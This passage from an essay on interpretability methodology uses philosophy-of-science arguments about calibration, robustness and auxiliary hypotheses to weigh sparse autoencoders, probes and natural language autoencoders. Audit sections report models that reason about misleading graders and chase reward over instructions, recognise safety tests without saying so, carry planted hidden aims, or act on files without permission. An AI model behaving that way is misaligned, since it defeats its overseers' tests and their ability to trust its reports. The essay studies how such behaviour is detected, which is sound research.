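Null controls can also show how much a method depends on its assumptions. Some researchers test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by looking for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate steps. They use the map to change one step inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of cases where it does is called interchange intervention accuracy. Most of this work uses linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations so that each step of the algorithm has its own directions.

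Since some networks store information non-linearly, allowing more flexible maps might seem an improvement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, given four other conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
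- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input from the activation. It can then run the algorithm on that input and produce an activation that makes the network output the required answer. The map therefore implements the algorithm, and the network only passes on the result.

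Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task perfectly. Small trained models that can't do the task also matched it, though less closely. Both results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. With linear maps, a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the accuracy of the match rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

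Earlier studies therefore relied heavily on the assumption of linearity. A linear map can't do much calculation of its own, so when one succeeds, more of the success is due to the network. But this doesn't show that the network's representations are linear, and if they aren't, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have been doing a little of the calculation too.

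Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A null control gives a rough guide, because a map that fits random networks as well as the trained one is too flexible to be evidence about training. Testing on new data can also help. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared during the maps' training, accuracy was low. The flexible map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule that the network follows.

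### The experimenters' regress

These tests all use one system to judge a tool meant for another. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this can't settle a real dispute. He studied the early search for gravitational waves, in which the physicist Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars had detected them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they needed to know whose detector was good. A good detector gives the right result, but they disagreed about whether the right result was "waves" or "no waves". Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and concluded that the evidence alone could not have ended the argument.

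SAEs have the same problem. Researchers want an SAE that finds a model's concepts because they don't already know what those concepts are, so they can't directly check whether it has found them.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that scientists escape the circle by calibration. If a spectroscope correctly shows the known lines of hydrogen, they have reason to trust it on an unknown gas. Weber's critics similarly put surrogate signals, pulses of known energy, into their detectors and checked whether their analysis found them. Their method found the pulses better than Weber's preferred method did. Weber answered that real waves might produce signals of a different shape. The critics then also tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber also failed an accidental null control when he reported simultaneous signals in two detectors from recordings that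 were actually more than four hours apart.

Collins replied that calibration assumes the surrogate signal resembles the real one, which Weber denied. Collins was right about this, but people can investigate whether the two are alike, so the argument is no longer circular. Physicists were well placed to do so because general relativity describes what a gravitational wave should do to a metal bar. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of what a concept should look like in a language model, so their planted answers are easier to doubt.

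SAEs trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data show several of the quirks that researchers had already seen with language models, which is some evidence that the data resembles real activations. For example, the designs that reconstruct activations best are not the ones with the best latents. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many directions to plant and how they should be related, and they warn that real networks may have features nobody has thought to include. Such details can greatly affect the results. When Chanin varied the artificial data in reasonable ways, one score's correlation with the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The score did very well on the first version, so testing it on that version alone would have been misleading.

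Tests on hidden aims have the same problem. The planted behaviour in the *AuditBench* models was easier to find when their makers had used invented documents to plant it than when they had used examples of the behaviour. A real hidden aim might develop over a long training run, alongside everything else the model learns, and be harder to find than either. Success rates on planted aims may therefore overstate how often real ones would be found, though nobody has a set of natural cases to compare them with.

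The sensible response is to plant known answers in several different ways and check whether the tool's success depends on the method. To test the "guilt" latent in Mythos Preview, researchers could teach a model an arbitrary rule, have it break the rule in some transcripts and only read about rule-breaking in others, and repeat this with different training methods. If the latent separated the two kinds of transcript only when the model had learned the rule from invented documents, the researchers would have learned something about those documents but little about guilt.

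## Checking a finding with tools that assume different things

Researchers can test a tool on several systems, each with known answers planted in a different way. They can also keep the system the same and vary the tool. For example, if an SAE and a very different method both indicated that Mythos Preview represented its plan as wrong, the finding would no longer depend on the SAE alone.

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently, because all of his models simplified nature. If they still lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Harris reports in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that people still argue about what this slogan means and whether it is true.

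Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied the idea to observations and measurements as well as models. The essay opens with the philosopher Charles Peirce's view that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Philosophers now call a result robust if several methods with independent assumptions support it. In the most famous case, the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods relied on phenomena as different as electrochemistry and the jiggling of particles in water, and their agreement helped persuade scientists that atoms exist.

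In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking used microscopes to make this argument. Electron microscopes show small dark spots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Researchers can check whether the microscope creates the spots by looking at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light. If the spots appear in the same places, they are probably real, because it would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern. This doesn't show what the spots are, and Nederbragt (2003) points out that Hacking suggested using biochemistry to find out.

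### Objections to the argument from agreement

In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Richard Levins's slogan that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If at least one of several models is true, they argued, then anything all the models imply is true. But if all the models are false, as "lies" suggests, their agreement doesn't show that the shared conclusion is true, and may come from an assumption they have in common.

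Defenders of robustness reply that agreement between models can show which assumptions a result doesn't depend on. In many models of predators and prey, for example, a poison that kills both species leaves prey more common relative to predators. If this still happens when modellers change how quickly the predators get full, the result doesn't depend on that detail. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* describes the gain as greater confidence in the claim "if C then R", where C is the core that the models share and R is the result. Whether C is true is a separate question. The models' simplifications must also be independent, or they could all introduce similar errors. Plutynski takes a middle position, calling robustness in evolutionary genetics a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

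This objection has less force against instruments, because their readings depend partly on the thing they measure. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) raises problems that do apply to instruments. Scientists often have only one technique for a subject. When they have two, they may have calibrated the newer one against the older, in which case the two are not independent. Stegenga's main complaint is that different methods usually disagree. At the time, for example, clinicians thought influenza spread by contact, because outbreaks didn't scatter over long distances and staff rarely caught it without close contact. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Advice to trust whatever the methods agree on didn't help resolve this disagreement.

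Stegenga accepts that agreement is valuable when it occurs, and it may occur more often than the influenza case suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* mentions methods of reading DNA sequences that use different chemical processes and often give the same answer. Disagreement is useful too, because it reveals an error that a researcher with one tool would have missed.

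### The structure that came from the fixative

From about 1960, microbiologists believed that some bacteria contain a folded membrane structure, which they called the mesosome. It appeared only in electron microscopes, which need a vacuum and extremely thin samples, so researchers first had to preserve the cells, usually with osmium tetroxide. They saw mesosomes under various conditions and proposed functions for them. The microscopist Woutera van Iterson thought they might be the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Antoinette Ryter's work led to a model in which mesosomes attach DNA to the cell membrane and divide to separate copies of the DNA.

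Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to use a different technique, freezing living cells, breaking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (2023), Nanninga recalls finding no mesosomes in cells prepared this way. When Nanninga treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Conference audiences responded with disbelief and sometimes hostility, and Nanninga's 1971 paper concluded only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in chemically fixed cells. By the mid-1980s, after other experiments had shown that such chemicals damage membranes, microbiologists agreed that the chemical preparation had created the mesosomes.

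Philosophers disagree about whether robustness exposed the mistake. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it had failed to, because for 15 years microscopists had treated pictures from various techniques as evidence for something that didn't exist. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the more robust body of data ultimately counted against mesosomes, and that this was why microscopists rejected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, argued that robustness played no part. On this account, microscopists trusted their pictures while they had reason to think the preparation reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that it wasn't.

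Hudson's account fits Nanninga's experiment best. Nanninga added one step to a procedure and saw the structure appear, which is an ordinary test of cause and effect. But Nanninga could run this test only because a second technique worked without the fixative, so Culp was right that a different kind of method mattered. The methods that impressed people earlier seem to have differed mostly in steps that weren't at fault.

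A structure created by a fixative can still be evidence of a real difference between samples. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022), researchers often saw mesosome-like structures in bacteria exposed to a toxin, but the structures were not prominent in unexposed bacteria. The researchers accept that fixatives can create such structures, but take the difference as a sign that the toxin had damaged the membranes.

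### When more agreement counts for less

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model represents some concept. Each available tool gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time if the concept is there and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. A positive result from one tool raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If the tools' errors are independent, a positive result from a second tool raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or 0.95.

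Now suppose that all the tools rest on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, every tool gives a positive result whether or not the concept is there. After n positive results, the probability that the concept is there is

P = (0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1) / [(0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1)]

The first 0.9 in each product is the chance that the assumption holds.

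| Number of tools, all positive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is there, if errors are independent | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Concept is there, if the tools share the assumption | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Shared assumption is false | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

When the tools share an assumption, confidence that the concept is there is highest after three positive results and then falls. Working tools sometimes miss, so even if the concept is there, ten of them would all find it only 35 per cent of the time. If the assumption is false, all ten would report finding it every time. A longer run of positives therefore makes it more likely that the assumption is false, in which case the results tell us nothing about the concept. With enough positive results, the probability that the concept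 is there returns to its starting value of 0.5.

One negative result among ten can therefore be reassuring. In this example, it proves that the assumption holds, and the probability rises above 0.99. The example is extreme because a false assumption makes every tool give a positive result. If it instead made each tool give a positive result 95 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.92 after nine positives out of ten and 0.86 after ten out of ten.

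In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect for police line-ups, using error rates from eyewitness experiments. They assumed that guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, and that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased so that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95 per cent likely. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

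The benefit of using a different tool depends on how the tools fail. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is better. As *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) explains, they assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely random. A random instrument will eventually give inconsistent results, so consistent results suggest that the instrument works. Repeating a test on one instrument is therefore sometimes more informative than using another. But an instrument that always gives a positive result is also consistent. SAE latents affected by absorption fail just as consistently, so repeating a measurement with them is less reassuring.

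A second tool helps much more if it doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption. When only the first tool depends on it, two positive results give a probability of 0.94, which is higher than any number of tools that share the assumption can reach. Even a poor second tool of this kind, with a 70 per cent chance of detecting the concept and a 30 per cent false alarm rate, gives 0.88, the same as three good tools that share the assumption.

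### What interpretability tools have in common

Most interpretability tools assume that concepts are directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doesn't, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

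The table lists what a researcher must assume when using each tool to claim that a model represents a concept. It includes reading single neurons, a method that some researchers defended again in 2026.

| Assumption | SAE | Linear probe | Steering | Single neuron | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, along the neuron's axis | No |
| Few concepts are active at once | Yes | No | No | No | No |
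| The researcher chose suitable examples of the concept | No | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| A person or model describes the result correctly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered activations are realistic | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The explaining model adds nothing of its own | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An SAE, a probe and steering can all give the same result without testing the assumption in the first row. For example, all three could pick out Monday in a model that arranges the days of the week in a circle.

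Tools can also share weaknesses that don't appear in the table. A probe and an SAE may have the same gap in their training text, or the same language model may have labelled the examples for both. Steering with an SAE latent also depends on the SAE's dictionary.

### How Anthropic's researchers checked what an NLA wrote

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked several findings by other means. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA's text suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of, for example, Russian. In one prompt, this suggestion appeared before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, the NLA's text mentioned the new language well before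 the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned any other.

The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data like this. This is strong support because it doesn't depend on reading activations. It confirms the suspected cause of the behaviour more directly than it confirms that the model held a belief about the user.

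In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check, the researchers used SAE latents to trace what had influenced the answer, and found that a latent for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question. The two tools pair well because neither depends on the other's main assumption. The SAE assumes that concepts are directions, and the NLA assumes that a language model can describe each activation accurately.

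NLAs also suggested that Mythos Preview was privately reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded its work. The team studied a simpler version of this in Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number while the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, used the NLA's second network to turn the edit into a direction, and steered the model with it. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is evidence that the text captured something the model used, but it comes from a different model than Mythos Preview, and the behaviour was so fragile that it didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

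### Three tests of one claim

The audit's most important claim was that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect it. They compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

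The NLA's readings mostly moved as predicted. On 10 of 16 tests, the NLA indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned it. In ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests. Steering moved the readings in the expected direction, and realistic prompts never raised them, though some of the differences were within the noise.

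All three comparisons use the same NLA, so they are less independent than they seem. The NLA might produce text about testing whenever an activation contains information typical of exam questions, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Real tests would still get higher readings than ordinary use, and realistic prompts would lower the readings. Steering might also raise them, because the researchers made the steering direction from a prompt that mentioned testing. The results are therefore better evidence that the model represents something related to tests than that it believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

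### When the explaining model invents things

NLAs often describe things that aren't in the text the model was reading. An NLA given a passage about Korean historical records might name a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring words. Recurring claims were more often true, but the team could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking. Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that the NLA makes every time.

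The explaining network could also infer something that the activation doesn't contain. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), worries that it might hallucinate the thoughts that a safety team wants to monitor. The risk is greater because the explaining network starts as a copy of the model under study. When researchers tested an NLA on a model with a planted aim, its text sometimes named the invented study that had taught the model that aim. The NLA's training text didn't include the study, but its starting weights came from a model that had learned about it. The name may have come from the activations or from those weights.

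An NLA also starts by learning to imitate another language model's guesses about what a model would be thinking about as it read a passage of text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers altered these guesses for an NLA on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, later training quickly removed it. When they asked for false guesses instead, the finished NLA explained 68 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, but only 0.7 per cent of its claims fitted the text.

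The normal NLA also did badly. Only 7.6 per cent of its claims fitted the text, down from 21 per cent before the main stage of training. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, so these figures may not apply to large models. But the comparison shows that two NLAs can rebuild activations about equally well while one is much less accurate, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an NLA's claims are true. Reconstruction may succeed anyway because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation.

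### Choosing a second tool by the assumption it drops

Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that statistical independence is the wrong way to define varied evidence, and favours an approach based on eliminating rival hypotheses. This suggests that researchers should choose a second tool by asking how the first result could be misleading:

1. State the finding, and list the ways the first tool could have given the same result if the finding were false.
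2. Pick the likeliest of these, and identify the assumption that would have failed.
3. Choose a tool or experiment that doesn't need that assumption and would probably give a different result if the finding were false.
4. Check for hidden links, such as shared training text, shared labels, or a second tool that someone adjusted until it matched the first.
5. Test the second tool on known answers and null controls, and write down the expected result before using it.

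For the "guilt" latent in Mythos Preview, different worries call for different checks.

| How the reading could mislead | Check that drops the assumption | Result that would count against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to words about guilt | Remove those words and run the model again | The latent goes quiet |
| The label is wrong | Train a probe on cases where the model breaks a rule and similar cases where it has permission | The probe finds no difference between the plan and a permitted action |
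| The model doesn't store guilt as a direction | Read the same activations with an NLA | The text never mentions wrongdoing |
| The model doesn't use the information | Remove the latent's contribution | The model behaves the same way |

None of these checks is decisive, and the NLA also needs checking, because it might write about guilt whenever a model empties files. Researchers could give it activations from a case in which the user had explicitly allowed the model to empty them. If it still wrote about guilt, its agreement with the SAE would be weak evidence. If it wrote about guilt only when the model lacked permission, the finding would be much stronger. If it mentioned guilt in neither case, its results would conflict with the SAE's, and the researchers would have to work out which tool was wrong.

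## Deciding what to blame when a result disappoints

Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century, when a planet strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravitation implied. By the 1840s Uranus was almost two arcminutes out of place, about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law might fail at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier instead kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that spot.

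In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving round by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43). He again blamed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen a new planet there, passing in front of the Sun, and people called it Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never confirmed it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that the error was in Newton's law, because general relativity accounts for the extra motion without a new planet.

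Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune and Vulcan. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to argue that an ad hoc hypothesis, one added to save a theory, can lead to a discovery. Vulcan shows that such a hypothesis can also fail, and in 1859 nobody could have told the two cases apart by logic alone.

### Good sense, probabilities and separate tests

Duhem argued that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is false, and he thought scientists decide by "good sense". His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who believed that light consists of particles. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water, contrary to the particle theory. Duhem thought Biot could have kept the theory by changing some other assumption without breaking any rule of logic, but that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense. This describes how scientists behave, but it is little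 help while they still disagree. Le Verrier presumably had as much good sense in 1859, when he wrongly attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to undiscovered bodies, as in 1846, when he correctly predicted Neptune from anomalies in the orbit of Uranus.

Bayesian philosophers try to replace good sense with a calculation. Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that a failed prediction can greatly lower the probability of an auxiliary hypothesis while barely lowering that of the theory. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's law a probability of 0.9 and the claim that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus a probability of 0.6. If both are true, Uranus can't stray from its predicted orbit. Suppose also that the observed straying has a probability of 0.02 if the law is true and there is another planet, and 0.01 if the law is false. After the observation, the probability of the law is still 0.88, but the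 probability that there is no unknown planet is only 0.07.

The hardest number to justify here is the 0.01, because "the law is false" covers countless other possible laws. In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a way to avoid it, by counting only the information that the theory h and the auxiliary a are not both true:

P(h after the failure) = [P(h) − P(h and a)] / [1 − P(h and a)]

With the same starting figures, the probability of the law falls to 0.78 and that of "no unknown planet" to 0.13. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification assumes much more than it seems to. It gives the wrong answer if the result is much more likely under one of the remaining possibilities than under another. For example, if the straying had a probability of 0.01 if there were another planet and 0.05 if the law were false, the probability of the law should fall to 0.42. Mercury's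 orbit became a case like this in 1915, when a rival theory predicted the exact discrepancy. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two Bayesian treatments and favours Dorling's.

Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that neither kind of calculation solves the problem. An astronomer who is initially confident in Newton's theory will blame the auxiliary hypothesis, and one who is doubtful may not, so the calculation mostly reflects what each already believed. Mayo points out that scientists often settle such questions, and says they do so by testing the auxiliary separately. The test has to be severe, meaning that the auxiliary would probably have failed it if it were false. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that auxiliaries can earn support from tests of their own.

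In 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to measure how much its gravity bends their light. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation gave 0.87. At Sobral in Brazil, one telescope gave 1.98 and another gave 0.93. The team blamed the second telescope because they thought the Sun had heated its mirror unevenly. Their evidence didn't depend on either theory. The stars were out of focus in that telescope's eclipse photographs but sharp in photographs it took at other times. When astronomers remeasured those eclipse photographs in 1979 with better equipment, they got about 1.55.

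A separate test needs assumptions too, so in principle Duhem's problem comes back. In practice the problem is often easier to solve here, because people who disagree about gravity can still agree that a photograph is blurred. I think Mayo is right about what to do when such a test is possible. When it isn't, a researcher still has to decide how much to believe, and the Bayesian calculation at least shows what the decision depends on.

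### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help to recognise users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data, but a probe limited to a few SAE latents should pick up fewer, provided that the latents correspond to real concepts.

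They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

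The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent separated even the training prompts properly. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had discarded some relevant information.

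SAEs did help in one way. The team learned from a latent for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They fixed this before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too. Because of these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

One of those other results came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They looked at difficult conditions where SAEs might show an advantage: few training examples, one answer much more common than the other, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For the first two, they tested whether a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on a validation set would get better final results by including SAE probes. On average,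 including them did not help, and SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2 per cent of datasets.

One failure was easy to trace. A latent for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also identified how an earlier comparison might have favoured SAEs. When an SAE probe could use every token in a prompt but the competing probe could use only the last, the SAE probe did better 19.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 8.7 per cent once the researchers gave the competing probe a good way to use every token too.

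*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The table compares SAEs with prompting, with LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning), and with the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

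| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which were written by a language model and often describe single words rather than broader ideas. The last two rows support this explanation for detection, where choosing latents with labelled examples closed most of the gap, but the same change did not improve steering.

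### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs by testing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on others, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

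This shows that some latents have much stronger effects than the 2025 scores suggested. But the comparison isn't quite fair to LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the earlier paper, which tested it on different concepts. Their concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also began with all the latents and kept the ones that matched a tag well, whereas someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good latent for it.

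Better labels may not be the main reason for the improvement either. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the old labels to their chosen latents, those latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones. They also mention that, unlike *AxBench*, they tuned the steering strength for each latent, but Wu and colleagues describe doing this too.

### A better dictionary

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, keep the superposition hypothesis and blame how SAEs apply it. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a concept can be a direction that no linear probe can read reliably. In their example, there are a million concepts, with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, enough for the non-linear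 method but not the linear one, though the constant factors could change that.

In their introduction, they blame the SAE's encoder, which has to work out all the strengths in one step. FISTA, a slower alternative, searches afresh for the few directions that best explain each activation. A slower search can correct an SAE's readings if the SAE's dictionary is right, as in the earlier example of Arabic and DNA.

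In their experiments, the fault lay instead in the directions the SAE had learned, and no encoder could make up for it. They made artificial activations from known directions and kept some combinations of concepts for testing. A probe might be trained on examples where concept 1 appeared only with concept 2, then tested on examples where it appeared with concept 3. FISTA was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations when it used the true dictionary, but with the SAE's dictionary it did little better than the SAE's own encoder.

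They also replaced the SAE's way of learning a dictionary with an older, slower one. With up to 500 concepts, the older method beat a linear probe on new combinations, by 92 per cent to 83 in one comparison. With thousands of concepts, it also learned poor directions and fell behind the probe. So the problem has a solution, but nobody has shown how to find it at close to the scale of a language model.

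The slower method's advantage on real activations is small so far. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 for a linear probe and 94.6 for an SAE. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.2, so a year after Kantamneni and colleagues' results, SAEs still had no advantage on ordinary probing. These datasets don't hold back any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public test on natural text does. Their most distinctive prediction, that linear probes will fail on new combinations where a good dictionary succeeds, is therefore untested on real models. Smith and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close to testing it, since it paired harmful requests with new jailbreaks, and the linear probe made almost no mistakes.

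### A different job, or a different test

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, think that people have been using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In all the disappointing tests, the researcher names a concept at the start and uses the SAE to detect it or steer towards it. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has an advantage. SAEs have done better at finding concepts that researchers haven't named in advance, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people will click on it.

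Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the results, so it is bound to fit those results. It would gain support if SAEs kept beating other methods at discovery, but the evidence for that is mixed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, then found that they could have learned the same thing from an ordinary probe by checking which tokens it responded to most. In *AuditBench*, the best tools for discovering hidden behaviours didn't use the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen's result fits Peng and colleagues' view better than it first appears, because they started with the latents and then found which concepts those latents represented.

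Samuel Marks, who helped lead the audit in which teams searched for a model's hidden aim, objected that Smith and colleagues had really tested a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe cope with unfamiliar prompts. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the DeepMind study, replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

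Kantamneni and colleagues share Marks's doubt to some extent, and suggest testing it on small models whose true features are known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran such a test with artificial data, and a perfect dictionary did help. But their probes had to detect only one concept. "Harmful intent" might depend on dozens of concepts, or on what the people who labelled the data considered harmful. In either case, a short list of latents could fail however good the dictionary was.

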